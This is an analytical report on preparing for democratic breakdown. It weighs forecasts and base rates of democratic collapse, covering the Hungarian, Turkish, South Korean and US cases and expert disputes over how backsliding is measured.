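# Preparing for democratic collapse: weighing preventive action against the cost of alarmist forecasts

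## What the warnings say and what preparedness means

Preparing for democratic collapse means acting in advance on the possibility that an elected government will end democracy in its own country. Opposition politicians, political scientists, journalists and private citizens all urge such preparation at times, and their proposals range from getting a second passport to holding a general strike. The debate has been prominent in the United States since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, but people in Türkiye, Venezuela and Hungary had it earlier. Fears for democracy come from more than one political side. Many of Trump's supporters concluded after 2020 that Democrats had stolen the presidential election and that American elections no longer counted for much, though the courts rejected their claims.

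This report distinguishes democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of democracy by an elected government, from democratic breakdown, the point at which a country stops meeting a stated minimum definition of democracy. A country can backslide for years without breaking down, and people who use different minimum definitions will disagree about when a breakdown happened. "Incumbent" here means the leader or party now in office.

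### How elected governments end democracy

During the Cold War, the usual threat to a democracy was its own army. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, found that the chance of a democracy facing a coup attempt had fallen steeply since the 1960s, while "executive aggrandizement" had become more common. In executive aggrandizement, an elected leader weakens the checks on the office one by one through legislation, referendums and friendly courts, so that each step can pass for the will of the voters.

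Hungary is the standard example. *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* (Levitsky and Way, 2020) describes how Prime Minister Viktor Orbán used a parliamentary supermajority from 2010 to pack the Constitutional Court, take control of state media and much of the private media, and redraw electoral districts in his party's favor. Elections continued throughout. Orbán lost the April 2026 election and left office, according to an editors' note in a Chinese translation of the essay published that year.

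Democratic backsliding is slow enough that researchers use its pace to define it. In *Alarm or Caution?*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Somer and McCoy (2026) count an episode as backsliding only if a country's score on a widely used 0-to-1 index of liberal democracy declines for at least five years and by at least 0.1 in total. The score also can't fall by more than 0.084 in any one year, because that is the average drop that coups produce.

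A self-coup is the fast version of democratic collapse, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution or shuts down another branch of government all at once. Alberto Fujimori did it in Peru in 1992. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, tried on December 3, 2024, when he declared martial law on late-night television while soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly. Lawmakers broke through and voted to repeal the decree within hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and in July 2026 the Supreme Court made a seven-year prison sentence final while he appealed a life sentence for rebellion (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*).

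The remaining route is for an incumbent to postpone, cancel or refuse to accept an election. Trump tried to overturn his defeat in 2020, and Jair Bolsonaro tried to overturn his in Brazil in 2022, but both left office. Ukraine in late 2018 is a less clear case. President Petro Poroshenko declared martial law after a Russian naval attack, and the declaration would have delayed the coming presidential election. Opposition, some of it from his own allies, forced him to amend it, and he then lost the election badly. Ukrainians had to react before they could know whether he was responding to Russia or trying to stay in power, which can't always be determined from the text of a decree.

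### Competitive authoritarianism

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way coined the term "competitive authoritarianism" in 2002 for regimes that are neither democracies nor full dictatorships. In their original wording, reprinted by the Journal of Democracy, incumbents break democratic rules so often that the regime "fails to meet conventional minimum standards for democracy," even though people still treat elections as the main way to win power. Their 2010 book, *Competitive Authoritarianism*, summarizes this as competition that is "real but unfair." The opposition is legal and campaigns seriously, but it faces tax audits, lawsuits, hostile broadcasters and prosecutors who pursue only one side. Levitsky and Way counted 32 such regimes in 2019.

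Incumbents in these systems sometimes lose, which makes warnings about them hard to test cleanly. In *The Path to American Authoritarianism*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, Levitsky and Way wrote that "U.S. democracy will likely break down during the second Trump administration." They meant that the country would cease to meet the standard democratic criteria of full adult suffrage, free and fair elections, and broad protection of civil liberties. They added that it would not become a one-party state, that Trump would not be able to rewrite the Constitution, and that Republicans could lose in 2028.

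By October 2026, Levitsky and Way had concluded that the forecast had come true. In *Competitive Authoritarianism in America* (2026), they judged that the United States had become competitive authoritarian, to a degree comparable with Orbán's Hungary, and that the new regime would probably not last. Levitsky was less categorical in an interview with Rupar and Benson (2026), *Steve Levitsky on the slide into "competitive authoritarianism"*, published shortly before midterm elections that the interviewers' introduction called a last chance for voters. He called the country "obviously a borderline case" on which smart people will disagree. His test was whether people had begun to change their behavior, for instance whether media owners had altered their programming for fear of what the government might do. That is a reasonable test, but most people picture something very different when they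 hear that democracy is about to collapse, and much of the quarrel over such warnings comes from that difference.

### The vocabulary of forecasts

A warning of breakdown is a forecast, and one way to assess it is to check the base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. The cases chosen as comparable are the reference class, and the choice can determine the answer. According to Chin and Wright, who built a data set of coups and wrote about Yoon's attempt in Asia Times, more than four in five self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders succeed. Based on that class alone, Yoon was likely to succeed. But Levitsky and Way point to a narrower class, presidents with approval ratings below 30 percent, and name two members, Yoon and Pedro Castillo of Peru, who both failed. Two cases are weak evidence, and narrow classes usually have this problem.

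Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about 30 percent of the events they give a 30 percent chance occur. A common way to score forecasts is the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80 percent chance to a breakdown that never comes scores 0.64 on that question, compared with 0.25 for someone who answers 50 percent to every question.

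Political forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, can change the outcome they predict. A forecast is self-fulfilling if people's belief in it makes the event more likely, as when opposition voters decide that the election is rigged and stay home. It is self-defeating if their belief makes the event less likely, as when the same voters turn out in force. Since a warning may fail to come true because people believed it, it should count as a false alarm only if the event would not have happened even without the warning.

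### Three calls to prepare

A 2023 essay on an online discussion forum argued that most democratic Western countries would probably become fascist dictatorships within a decade, and presented this as the most likely outcome rather than a tail risk. It recommended only that readers be aware of the trend, allow for it in their plans and do what they could to soften it.

In 2025, Levitsky and Way made a narrower forecast and a more definite request. They worried less about arrests than about people withdrawing from opposition. A chief executive who needs a government contract stops giving to the opposition, an editor softens a headline, or a young lawyer decides not to run for office. Each choice makes sense for the person making it, but together they weaken the opposition. Levitsky and Way therefore urged it to keep competing, writing that "the opposition can win only if it stays in the game."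 The forecast got more attention than this advice. In Fresh Air's *Harvard professor offers a grim assessment of American democracy under Trump* (2025), the host introduced Levitsky by quoting the sentence about breakdown.

Brian Klaas, another political scientist, asked for the most action. About six weeks into Trump's second term, in The Garden of Forking Paths' *Is American democracy doomed?*, he called for nonviolent resistance through targeted boycotts, steady mass protests and, eventually, coordinated general strikes. "Don't wait for instructions," he told readers, warning that the feeling that nothing could be done was self-fulfilling. He also advised them to understand competitive authoritarianism but to say "authoritarianism" and "despot" in public, because people know those words. This is probably sound campaign advice, but it removes the threshold that would let anyone check the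 warning later.

### Four kinds of preparedness

Private precautions protect the person or organization that takes them. A family applies for a second citizenship or moves some savings abroad; a charity copies its records and finds a lawyer before it needs one. Most of these precautions harm nobody, but some do. An executive who stops funding the opposition is also taking a precaution, and Levitsky and Way's central argument is that enough precautions of that sort help bring about the democratic collapse they are meant to guard against.

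Public warnings are meant to change what other people believe. They are easy to issue, but their main drawback is that they make the next warning less credible. Opposition tactics are actions that parties, unions and movements take against the incumbent, such as lawsuits and strikes.

The last kind consists of laws and plans made in advance, ideally before anyone knows whom they will bind. South Korea already had such a rule in 2024, which obliges the president to lift martial law if the National Assembly votes to end it. The United States has protected its civil servants since 1883 and gives FBI directors ten-year terms so that they outlast the president who appoints them. Some countries go further and follow the doctrine of militant democracy, which holds that a democracy may restrict those who would use its freedoms to abolish it, for example by banning a party. All these rules still depend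 on people to insist on them. Christopher Wray resigned as FBI director before his term ended, after Trump said he would fire him.

These measures differ sharply in who bears the burden if the breakdown never comes. An unused passport costs its owner a fee, while an unneeded general strike harms everyone, including people who never believed the warning.

### Alarmists, cautioners and strategic alarmists

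People who care equally about democracy often disagree about whether it is in danger. Somer and McCoy use the term "regime uncertainty" for doubt about whether a government's acts are ordinary policy or a threat to democracy. Gradual change increases this doubt. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman studied sixteen cases and likewise found that step-by-step abuses divide and disorient oppositions.

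Somer and McCoy sort the defenders of democracy into three groups. Alarmists see an imminent threat and want extraordinary measures before it is too late. Cautioners see violations but no imminent danger yet, and want the opposition to stick to normal politics. Strategic alarmists see the same threat as alarmists but prefer mostly normal politics, because they doubt that the public is convinced or that the opposition is strong enough for anything else. Somer and McCoy use "alarmist" as a neutral term for someone who may be right.

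The authors then cross two distinctions, between methods that work inside political institutions and methods outside them, and between normal and extraordinary ones.

| | Normal context (no imminent threat) | Extraordinary context (imminent threat) |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional methods | **A.** Motions of censure, opposition to particular bills, judicial review, electoral alliances | **B.** Impeachment, whistleblowing, walkouts, party bans, judicial activism, broad pro-democracy alliances, nonviolent protests against the incumbent, recall votes, constitutional hardball (legal moves that break unwritten norms), government shutdowns |
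| Non-institutional methods | **C.** Short strikes in one sector, consumer boycotts, sit-ins and protests over single issues | **D.** General strikes, election boycotts, civil disobedience, armed resistance, promissory coups |

Cautioners keep to box A, while alarmists turn to B and D. Strategic alarmists will consider A, B and C but refuse D. Klaas's list starts in C and ends in D. Staying in the game, as Levitsky and Way want, requires only A and B.

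Box D's extraordinary remedies include both civil disobedience and the promissory coup, in which plotters oust an elected government and promise to restore democracy soon. At least one of these remedies, the coup, is itself a common way for a democracy to end. Bermeo looked at twelve promissory coups that succeeded in democracies between 1990 and 2012 and found that few led quickly to competitive elections and even fewer to better democracies.

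The three groups reasoned differently about Türkiye's 2010 constitutional referendum. The governing Justice and Development Party put 26 amendments to voters as one package. Most were welcome reforms, such as collective bargaining for civil servants. A few made it possible for the government to fill the courts with loyalists, though it denied wanting to. Cautioners weighed the amendments one at a time, found more good than bad, and voted yes under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes." Alarmists considered the package alongside the party's earlier appointments and rhetoric and said the damage might be irreversible. Some wanted a boycott or a general strike. Strategic alarmists also distrusted the government but voted yes, hoping a favorable result would keep it moderate.

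The package passed. Bermeo records that the president gained the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court, and that more than three thousand sitting judges lost their posts within six months of a further law in 2014. The alarmists had read the government correctly, but the outcome does not show whether their boycott or strike would have stopped it. Nor does the case show that alarm is the safer habit. Somer and McCoy compare it with the British vote to leave the European Union in 2016, which split the country far more visibly but, in their judgment, posed no imminent threat to democracy.

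People can therefore do harm by overreacting or by waiting too long. If they raise the alarm over an ordinary government, they may lose credibility, shut down public services or strike needlessly, and persuade their own side that voting is pointless. If the threat is real and they stay calm, they may object only after the judges who would have heard them are gone. They have to choose while they are still unsure which government they face, and their choice may change what that government does. How likely must a breakdown be, and how good the evidence, to justify each kind of preparation?

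## How often democracies break down

The historical odds of a democratic breakdown depend on which democracies are counted. Rich, long-established democracies have almost never failed, so their risk in any one year is less than 1 percent. But of the democracies that went into serious decline after 1900, more than 70 percent eventually failed. The United States is a rich, old democracy that many experts now think is in serious decline, so both figures appear in arguments about it.

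### Rich, old democracies

Daniel Treisman, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has made the fullest case for the low figure. In a 2018 article for Good Authority, a political science site, he wrote that no democracy had failed with income per head above $22,000 or after surviving for 65 years. In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) revised those limits to about $26,000 and 52 years, excluding foreign occupations. The new income limit came from Hungary, which fell below the democratic threshold in two of his data sets in 2018. Such limits are only the highest values so far and can change quickly. Still, American income per head in 2018 was about $55,000, more than double the new limit.

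Treisman also modeled each democracy's hazard, the chance that it will fail in a given year if it has survived until then. The model included income per head, growth, years of democracy, the number of earlier breakdowns and the previous year's democracy score. It also included whether the country had a presidential system, how democratic its neighbors were, whether the Cold War had ended, and whether democracies around the world were growing faster than dictatorships. Income and growth mattered a good deal. On one data set, tripling a country's income cut its hazard roughly in half, and each extra percentage point of growth cut it by about 8 percent.

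He ran the model on several data sets because scholars disagree on the threshold for democracy. Polity scores countries from −10 to 10 and goes back to the early 1800s. Freedom House, an American nonprofit, has rated countries as free, partly free or not free since 1972. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), based at the University of Gothenburg, surveys thousands of experts. The Lexical Index records whether a country meets a list of basic electoral conditions. For a country with American characteristics, the estimated yearly chance of falling below the threshold was 0.04 percent with Polity, 0.07 percent with V-Dem, 0.6 percent with Freedom House and 0.00002 percent with the Lexical Index.

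The largest of these estimates is 30,000 times the smallest, and Treisman advises readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously. He puts more weight on the comparisons. Based on the Polity data, Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to lose its democracy than the United States was in 2018, and Chile in 1972, the year before its coup, was 234 times more likely. Of the democracies that failed, Greece in 1949 had the lowest risk, at 0.21 percent, about five times the American figure. The American economy would have had to shrink by about 62 percent in a year for the country's risk to reach Chile's, which was still only 11 percent.

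The model predicts reasonably well on data not used to fit it. Treisman fitted a simple version, with only income and state capacity, to data up to 1999 and used it to predict how many democracies would fail from 2000 to 2018. On Polity's definition he predicted 22 failures, and 22 occurred. On V-Dem's definition he predicted 19, and 40 occurred. Adding growth and each country's democratic record raised the V-Dem prediction to 46.

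The main weakness of Treisman's estimate is that none of its inputs describes the incumbent. Two presidents who take office in the same economy get the same risk, whatever they have said they will do. Treisman wanted to include political polarization but found no reliable measure that covered enough countries and years. His estimate is therefore best used as a starting point and adjusted for who is in office.

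The claim that no democracy like the United States has ever failed also depends on excluding the United States itself in 2020, when Polity's coders scored it below their democratic line. Treisman argues that this score broke Polity's own rules. He may well be right, but having to exclude a case makes the record less impressive. *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023), the journal version of the paper, still rates an American breakdown as extremely unlikely. It calls the fear of a global slide into autocracy "premature," where the draft had called it "exaggerated."

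Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, reached a similar view from 235 spells of democracy between 1920 and 2019. They left out income from oil and minerals, which doesn't seem to protect democracy, and estimated the chance that a typical democracy of the early twenty-first century would last another twenty years. The chance was slightly better than one in three at an income of $1,000 per head, 60 percent at $5,000, 75 percent at $10,000 and 97 percent at $20,000. The last figure works out to a risk of breakdown of about 0.15 percent a year, in the same range as Treisman's estimates.

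Brownlee and Miao concede, however, that wealth seems to have protected democracies better from coups than from takeovers by their own elected leaders. Since 2000 the yearly chance of a coup has fallen by 0.9 percentage points, while the chance of a takeover by the chief executive has risen by 0.6. Political scientists used to cite a rule that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Türkiye was about 70 percent richer than that when its democracy fell under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, without a successful coup. Treisman modeled coups and takeovers separately and found that higher income went with fewer takeovers as well as fewer coups, but in the Freedom House data the link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

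Applying all of this to the United States requires extrapolation. Kaufman, in *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, calls it by far the wealthiest country to face a serious threat of democratic breakdown. If so, no earlier case can show how well an income of $55,000 protects a democracy under serious threat.

### Democracies already in decline

*How democracies prevail* (Boese et al., 2021) instead counts breakdowns among democracies already in decline. It uses V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, to find every episode of "autocratization" in a democracy from 1900 to 2019. An episode starts when the score drops by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total drop reaches 0.10. It ends when the score has stopped falling for about five years or has clearly begun to recover. The democracy has broken down if the country becomes a closed autocracy, or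 if it stays below V-Dem's threshold for democracy through an election or for five years.

They found 96 episodes in 64 countries. Democracies spent 4,374 country-years (one country observed for one year) outside an episode, so their chance of entering one was about 2.2 percent a year. Of the 84 episodes that had ended by 2019, 65, or 77 percent, ended in democratic breakdown. That proportion was almost the same before and after 1993, but episodes became much more frequent, rising from about 0.4 new ones a year to more than two.

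Mali shows why Boese and colleagues don't label any democracy safe. It got through a crisis over botched elections in 1997, then held regular elections for so long that outsiders called it a model for Africa, but a coup ended its democracy in 2012.

Brownlee and Miao studied much the same kind of decline and drew the opposite conclusion. They counted 30 countries that had backslid between 2000 and 2019, and democracy had broken down in only eight of them (27 percent). They add that Kurt Weyland studied 30 populist leaders in Europe and the Americas and found that only six had destroyed democracy.

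The estimates of 27 percent and 77 percent come from similar data but differ in how they count breakdowns. Both teams measured decline with the V-Dem index and a threshold of 0.10, but Brownlee and Miao identified breakdowns with the Lexical Index, which applies a different test. They also counted countries still sliding in 2019 as survivors, while Boese and colleagues set aside the twelve episodes that had not ended. Boese and colleagues count a sudden coup such as Mali's as a fatal episode, whereas 20 of the 28 breakdowns on Brownlee and Miao's list had no backsliding period before them. The choice of test also affects how Hungary is classified. Boese and colleagues list it as a failure, but Brownlee and Miao pointed out in 2022 that only one major research team had classified it as a non-democracy. They said it was easy to imagine an ordinary end to Orbán's career, which is roughly what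 voters gave him in April 2026.

Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, thinks many warnings rest on a simple mistake about probabilities, which he calls the "warning-signs fallacy." People with throat cancer often have a persistent cough, but most people with a persistent cough don't have throat cancer. Similarly, many democracies that collapsed had first had cowardly party elites or bitter polarization, but so had many that survived. This is a fair complaint about essays that compare a politician with Hitler because of one resemblance. It doesn't apply to Boese and colleagues, who asked how many of the countries with the warning sign later broke down as democracies.

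Somer and McCoy, whose definition of backsliding leaves out sudden collapses, found an even lower recovery rate of 16 percent, or four of 25 episodes. But a country that has not recovered may be stuck at a lower level of democracy without having broken down, so the share that did not recover can't be used as a breakdown rate.

V-Dem's researchers call it a "U-turn" when a country begins to democratize again within five years of a decline. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists ten U-turns under way in 2025. Brazil, Botswana, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland reversed their declines before democracy broke down. Democracy broke down briefly in Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia and was then restored, though Zambia no longer qualifies as a democracy. Benin remains an autocracy, and Thailand was already one when its decline began. In most of the recoveries that preserved or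 restored democracy, including all five that avoided breakdown, the turning point was an election or a change of government.

Nord and colleagues also count 44 countries in decline in 2025, of which 28 were democracies when the decline began. Fifteen of those 28 (54 percent) had already broken down. This share is lower than 77 percent partly because it is a snapshot. Eight of the 13 countries that were still democracies had joined the list only that year or the year before, so they had had little time to break down. But the list also omits countries that have recovered, such as Brazil and Poland, which raises the share.

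| Past cases counted | What happened to them | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A country like the United States in 2018, by V-Dem's definition (Treisman) | Breaks down in a given year | 0.07% |
| Democracies not in decline, 1900–2019 (Boese and colleagues) | Enter an episode in a given year | 2.2% |
| A typical democracy with an income of $20,000 (Brownlee and Miao) | Breaks down within 20 years | 3% |
| Countries that backslid, 2000–2019 (Brownlee and Miao) | Had broken down by 2019 | 27% |
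| Democracies in a current episode (Nord and colleagues) | Had broken down by 2025 | 54% |
| Completed episodes, 1900–2019 (Boese and colleagues) | Ended in breakdown | 77% |

### What a record without failures can prove

Even if old democracies have never failed, their risk of failing is not necessarily zero. In 2020 the political scientist Andrew Little argued on Twitter that a country as rich and as long democratic as the United States would almost certainly not become a dictatorship. Adam Przeworski, one of the best-known scholars of democratic survival, put the chance that either side would refuse to respect an American election result at 1 in 1.8 million. Skeptonomics' 2020 blog post *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* checked how much confidence the data could support.

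In the data set that Little had relied on, democracies at least 50 years old had accumulated 1,076 country-years without a single failure. Suppose that each year carries the same chance of failure, p, and that the years are independent. The probability of a clean record is then

(1 − p)^1076

If p were 1 percent, such a record would have had about one chance in 50,000, so a risk that high is hard to believe. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which the clean record would still have had a 5 percent chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving gives

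p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1076) ≈ 0.28 percent a year

An annual risk of 0.28 percent comes to 1 − (1 − 0.0028)^4, or about 1.1 percent, over a four-year presidential term. (The post gives 0.34 percent a year because it uses a two-sided interval.) The 1.1 percent figure is an upper bound, and the true risk could be much lower. The record is consistent with both Treisman's 0.04 percent a year and a risk seven times higher, but it can't establish odds of 1 in 1.8 million.

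The calculation assumes that the years are independent, but they aren't. One reason is that the same president usually governs for at least four years. This doesn't change the result, because treating the record as 269 four-year terms without a failure again gives an upper bound of 1.1 percent per term. Shocks that hit many countries together are a bigger problem for the calculation. A worldwide recession or a wave of imitation can endanger twenty democracies at once, and a decade without such shocks can spare all twenty. If the 1,076 years contain only as much information as 100 independent ones, the upper bound rises to about 3 percent a year and 11 percent over four years. Nobody knows how many independent years the record is equivalent to. The post puts the yearly risk between 0.2 and 1 percent but says there is no good way to choose within that range.

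A single average also hides how the risk varies from year to year. An average of 0.28 percent could mean a small risk every year, or almost none in most years and a large one in a few. People issue warnings in years they think are exceptional, and an average over mostly quiet years is of little use for estimating the risk in those years.

Relying on the clean record of old democracies also assumes that the threats to them have not changed. That record includes long periods when the main danger to a democracy was its army, and old democracies had mostly brought their armies under control. If elected leaders are now the main danger, the record covers a different threat from the one people are warning about.

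The count of zero failures is itself open to question. Treisman's own list of the longest-lived democracies to fail includes Greece in 1915, after 52 years by Polity's count, and Venezuela in 2008, after 51 by the Lexical Index. Levitsky and Way would now add the United States to the failures. Even one failure in a record of this length would raise the upper bound from 0.28 to about 0.44 percent a year.

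### Splitting the risk in two

Boese and colleagues' two stages offer a way to connect these numbers:

chance of breakdown = chance of being in an episode × chance that an episode is fatal

For the average democracy since 1900, the yearly chance of entering a fatal episode of decline is 2.2 percent times 77 percent, or about 1.7 percent. So the same data set supports a base rate of under 2 percent a year for a healthy democracy and 77 percent for one in decline. The 77 percent covers a whole episode, and episodes have averaged a little over five years.

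Treisman does not work with episodes, but his estimates imply how likely one is. His V-Dem estimate of the chance of breakdown in the United States is 0.07 percent a year. If 77 percent of episodes end in breakdown, the country's chance of entering one must have been about 0.09 percent a year. If only 27 percent do, as Brownlee and Miao's count suggests, it was about 0.26 percent. Nord and colleagues conclude that the United States has been in an episode since 2024, which puts the chance that it is in one at 100 percent. The estimates therefore differ by a factor of at least several hundred on whether the country is in an episode, and by a factor of about three on how often episodes end in breakdown.

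Much of this gap, but not all, arises because Treisman estimated the risk from data up to about 2018, while Nord and colleagues described 2025. An event with a yearly chance of 0.26 percent should happen about once in four centuries. Boese and colleagues had already placed the United States in an episode of decline from 2016, so V-Dem's data contain two in a decade. Either rich old democracies are much more prone to decline than that rate implies, or V-Dem's experts see decline too readily, or declines in such countries are usually harmless.

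Treisman seems open to the last of these. According to *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, a summary of his work by Stanford's Europe Center, he considers an erosion in the quality of American democracy quite plausible, even though the odds of a breakdown are very low. That would move part of the disagreement to the second factor. Some evidence against him comes from Boese and colleagues, who found that richer democracies were less likely to enter an episode but no more likely to survive one. Strong courts and a long democratic past helped at both stages. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, examine inequality as a driver of erosion, while Treisman found no sign that it raises the risk of breakdown. Both could be right if inequality makes erosion more likely to start but has little effect on how far it goes.

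Even so, the 77 percent is not a reliable estimate for the United States. Nord and colleagues' list of declining democracies now includes Italy and the United Kingdom, and a 77 percent chance of British democracy breaking down seems far too high. The historical episodes come from a mix of countries, many of them poor or newly democratic, and too few rich countries have had an episode to estimate a separate breakdown rate for them. Encouragingly, Brazil and the United States were both among the twelve unfinished episodes in 2019, and both democracies survived those episodes.

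The 77 percent figure also overstates the risk of breakdown for a country in its first year of decline. V-Dem's method counts an episode only once the total drop reaches 0.10, then dates its start back to the first decline. Declines that stop at 0.05 are not counted, so the breakdown rate among all countries that begin to decline must be lower.

### Who decides that a country is in decline

If the first factor matters most, how researchers measure it matters too. V-Dem relies heavily on experts who judge, for example, how much a government harasses journalists. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2023) compared ratings like these with facts that need less judgment, such as whether incumbents lose elections and accept defeat. (Little had also argued on Twitter that an American collapse was very unlikely.) The expert ratings show democracy declining around the world in the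 past decade, but the more factual indicators mostly don't. Incumbents still lose about as often as they used to, winners' margins have not grown, and leaders have not become better at evading term limits.

Little and Meng consider two compatible explanations for the gap. Rulers may have learned to weaken democracy in ways that don't show up in election results, or experts may, after years of gloomy news coverage, have begun to penalize conduct they would once have overlooked. They suspect that this change in expert judgment accounts for at least part of the gap. They can't rule out a major decline that only human judgment can detect, but they argue that the existing evidence doesn't justify believing in one.

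V-Dem's researchers replied that they had tested for growing pessimism among their coders and found no evidence of it. They also objected to the contrast between facts and judgments, since someone has to decide what counts as an election, or as losing one, before any "objective" coding can begin. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, also found no evidence of this bias among political scientists who rate American democracy. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* used the factual indicators to predict what the expert scores should be. It found that average democracy worldwide had held steady or, at most, declined modestly, and that Freedom House's ratings in particular had moved away from the observable record.

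Little and Meng's case is fairly strong for the global average, and anyone who cites a worldwide wave of autocratization as the background to a national warning should mention it. It is less helpful for the United States in 2025. The country held no regular federal election that year, so the indicators Little and Meng prefer, which are based on who wins and who concedes, could not have changed. V-Dem's score for American elections did not change either, because its experts reassess elections only in election years. The entire 2025 drop therefore came from the kind of judgment that Little and Meng distrust.

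On V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which combines elections with checks on power and civil liberties, the United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Most of the loss came in 2025, when the score fell by 24 percent and the country's world rank fell from 20th to 51st. The score for Congress's ability to check the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest in over a century, while the score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. A gradual change in mood among the experts who score countries would not produce such a sudden drop in one country, although their shared shock at one president might exaggerate it.

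Despite this, V-Dem still classifies the United States as a democracy. The country lost its "liberal democracy" classification for the first time in over 50 years and is now an "electoral democracy," though V-Dem notes that it might still belong in the higher category. It has backslid badly but has not broken down by V-Dem's minimum standard. The November 2026 midterms will be the first elections since 2024 to affect its score.

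These classes are very broad. The United States is in the same class as Canada and the United Kingdom, with the same note, while Mexico is in a lower class, electoral autocracy. But in surveys by Bright Line Watch, which regularly asks American political scientists to rate democracies from 0 to 100, Canada gets 88, the United Kingdom gets 83, and Mexico and the United States both get 60.

The American figure comes from Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), a survey of 568 political scientists in July 2026. The average rating was 67 just before Trump returned to office, fell to 53 by April 2025, and has since recovered to 60. The recovery is some evidence that these experts are not simply getting gloomier every year, although their past forecasts have been too pessimistic and Bright Line Watch corrects for this.

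In the same survey, 55 percent of the experts said the United States had free and fair elections but only moderate checks on those in power. Another 41 percent chose "unfair, tilted elections and weak checks," which is close to what Levitsky and Way call competitive authoritarianism. Only 3 percent saw strong checks, and 1 percent thought voters could no longer remove their leaders. So the profession is split on whether American democracy has already broken down, with a modest majority saying no.

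The wording may partly explain the split. Each answer option paired a view of elections with a view of checks on power, and none paired fair elections with weak checks, which is roughly how Nord and colleagues describe the country in 2025. An expert who held that view had to choose which half of it to give up. The experts were less bleak about the voting itself when asked narrower questions. Asked about the coming midterms, 82 percent were confident that votes nationwide would be counted as voters intended, and 81 percent said elections were mostly or fully free of pervasive fraud and manipulation. But only 4 percent said elections mostly or fully met the principle that district boundaries should not favor a party, so an expert could trust the vote count and still consider the contest unfair.

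The public was similarly divided, with 36 percent choosing fair elections with moderate checks and 34 percent choosing tilted elections with weak checks. Thirty-two percent of both Republicans and Democrats said that elections were tilted, but they may have meant different things. Only 25 percent of Republicans thought that elections were free of pervasive fraud, compared with 62 percent of Democrats.

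Bright Line Watch also asked the experts which description would most likely fit the United States in 2032. Only 28 percent chose tilted elections with weak checks, compared with the 41 percent who said that description already fit. Some of the experts who think it fits now evidently expect the country to recover by then.

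## Estimating what an incumbent will do

Base rates don't account for who is in office, so to improve on them a forecaster has to estimate what a particular leader will do. The evidence is usually thin, such as an angry speech, an odd appointment, or a rumor from a supposed insider. It can still support a probability if the forecaster states the claim exactly and asks how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false.

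### Turning a fear into a checkable claim

In August 2024 Kim Min-seok, a leading member of South Korea's opposition Democratic Party, said he had "well-founded reasons to believe" that President Yoon's government was drawing up a contingency plan for martial law. According to The Korea Times' *DPK's martial law claim backfires due to lack of evidence* (2024), the claim was hurting his own party, which could not prove it.

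Only insiders can see an incumbent's plans, but outsiders can check a forecast that names an act, a person and a deadline, as questions on the forecasting site Metaculus do. One example is the claim that Yoon will declare martial law somewhere in South Korea before January 1, 2025. A comparable claim for the United States would be that V-Dem's report on the year 2028 will classify the country as an autocracy. People could disagree with V-Dem's classification and still agree on what it had published.

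Whether an incumbent is planning something and whether it will happen are questions that can have different answers. Two years after Yoon declared martial law on December 3, 2024, prosecutors and judges still disagree about whether he had a plan in August 2024. The district court that sentenced him to life in prison found that he had decided only two days before the declaration. One team of special prosecutors dates the planning to before October 2023, and another has found signs that a military unit was preparing in the first half of 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel finds signs of martial law preparations since early 2024* (2026). An appeals court is due to rule in January 2027.

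In a separate case, the Seoul High Court found on December 4, 2026 that Yoon had approved drone flights into North Korea to create the conditions for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). Both courts could be right, since a leader can look for an excuse before deciding to use it. If so, "preparing martial law" can mean anything from wanting a pretext to issuing orders. Kim Min-seok was right that martial law was coming, though he may have been wrong about Yoon's plan for it.

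### Four steps to a breakdown

Take the claim that an incumbent will end democracy by canceling the next national election. The incumbent must want to cancel it, must try, must get enough officials and officers to cooperate, and must then make the cancellation stick against courts and crowds. A forecaster estimates the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies:

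0.6 (intent) × 0.5 (attempt) × 0.5 (cooperation) × 0.4 (success) = 0.06

In this hypothetical case, the leader probably wants to cancel the election but has only a 30 percent chance of trying and a 6 percent chance of succeeding. The numbers are invented, but the steep drop from wanting to succeeding is typical.

A vivid story makes it easy to forget that the probabilities of its steps have to be multiplied. If a writer describes the furious president, the loyal general, the frightened judges and the locked polling stations, each scene makes the next one easier to imagine, and readers come away with an estimate closer to 60 percent than to 6. Professionals make this mistake too. In an experiment from the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations, and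 another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would break off. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break accompanied by an invasion can't be more likely than a break of any kind.

Small errors also compound. A pessimist who raises each of the four numbers by 0.1 gets about 13 percent instead of 6 percent, and an optimist who lowers each by 0.1 gets about 2 percent.

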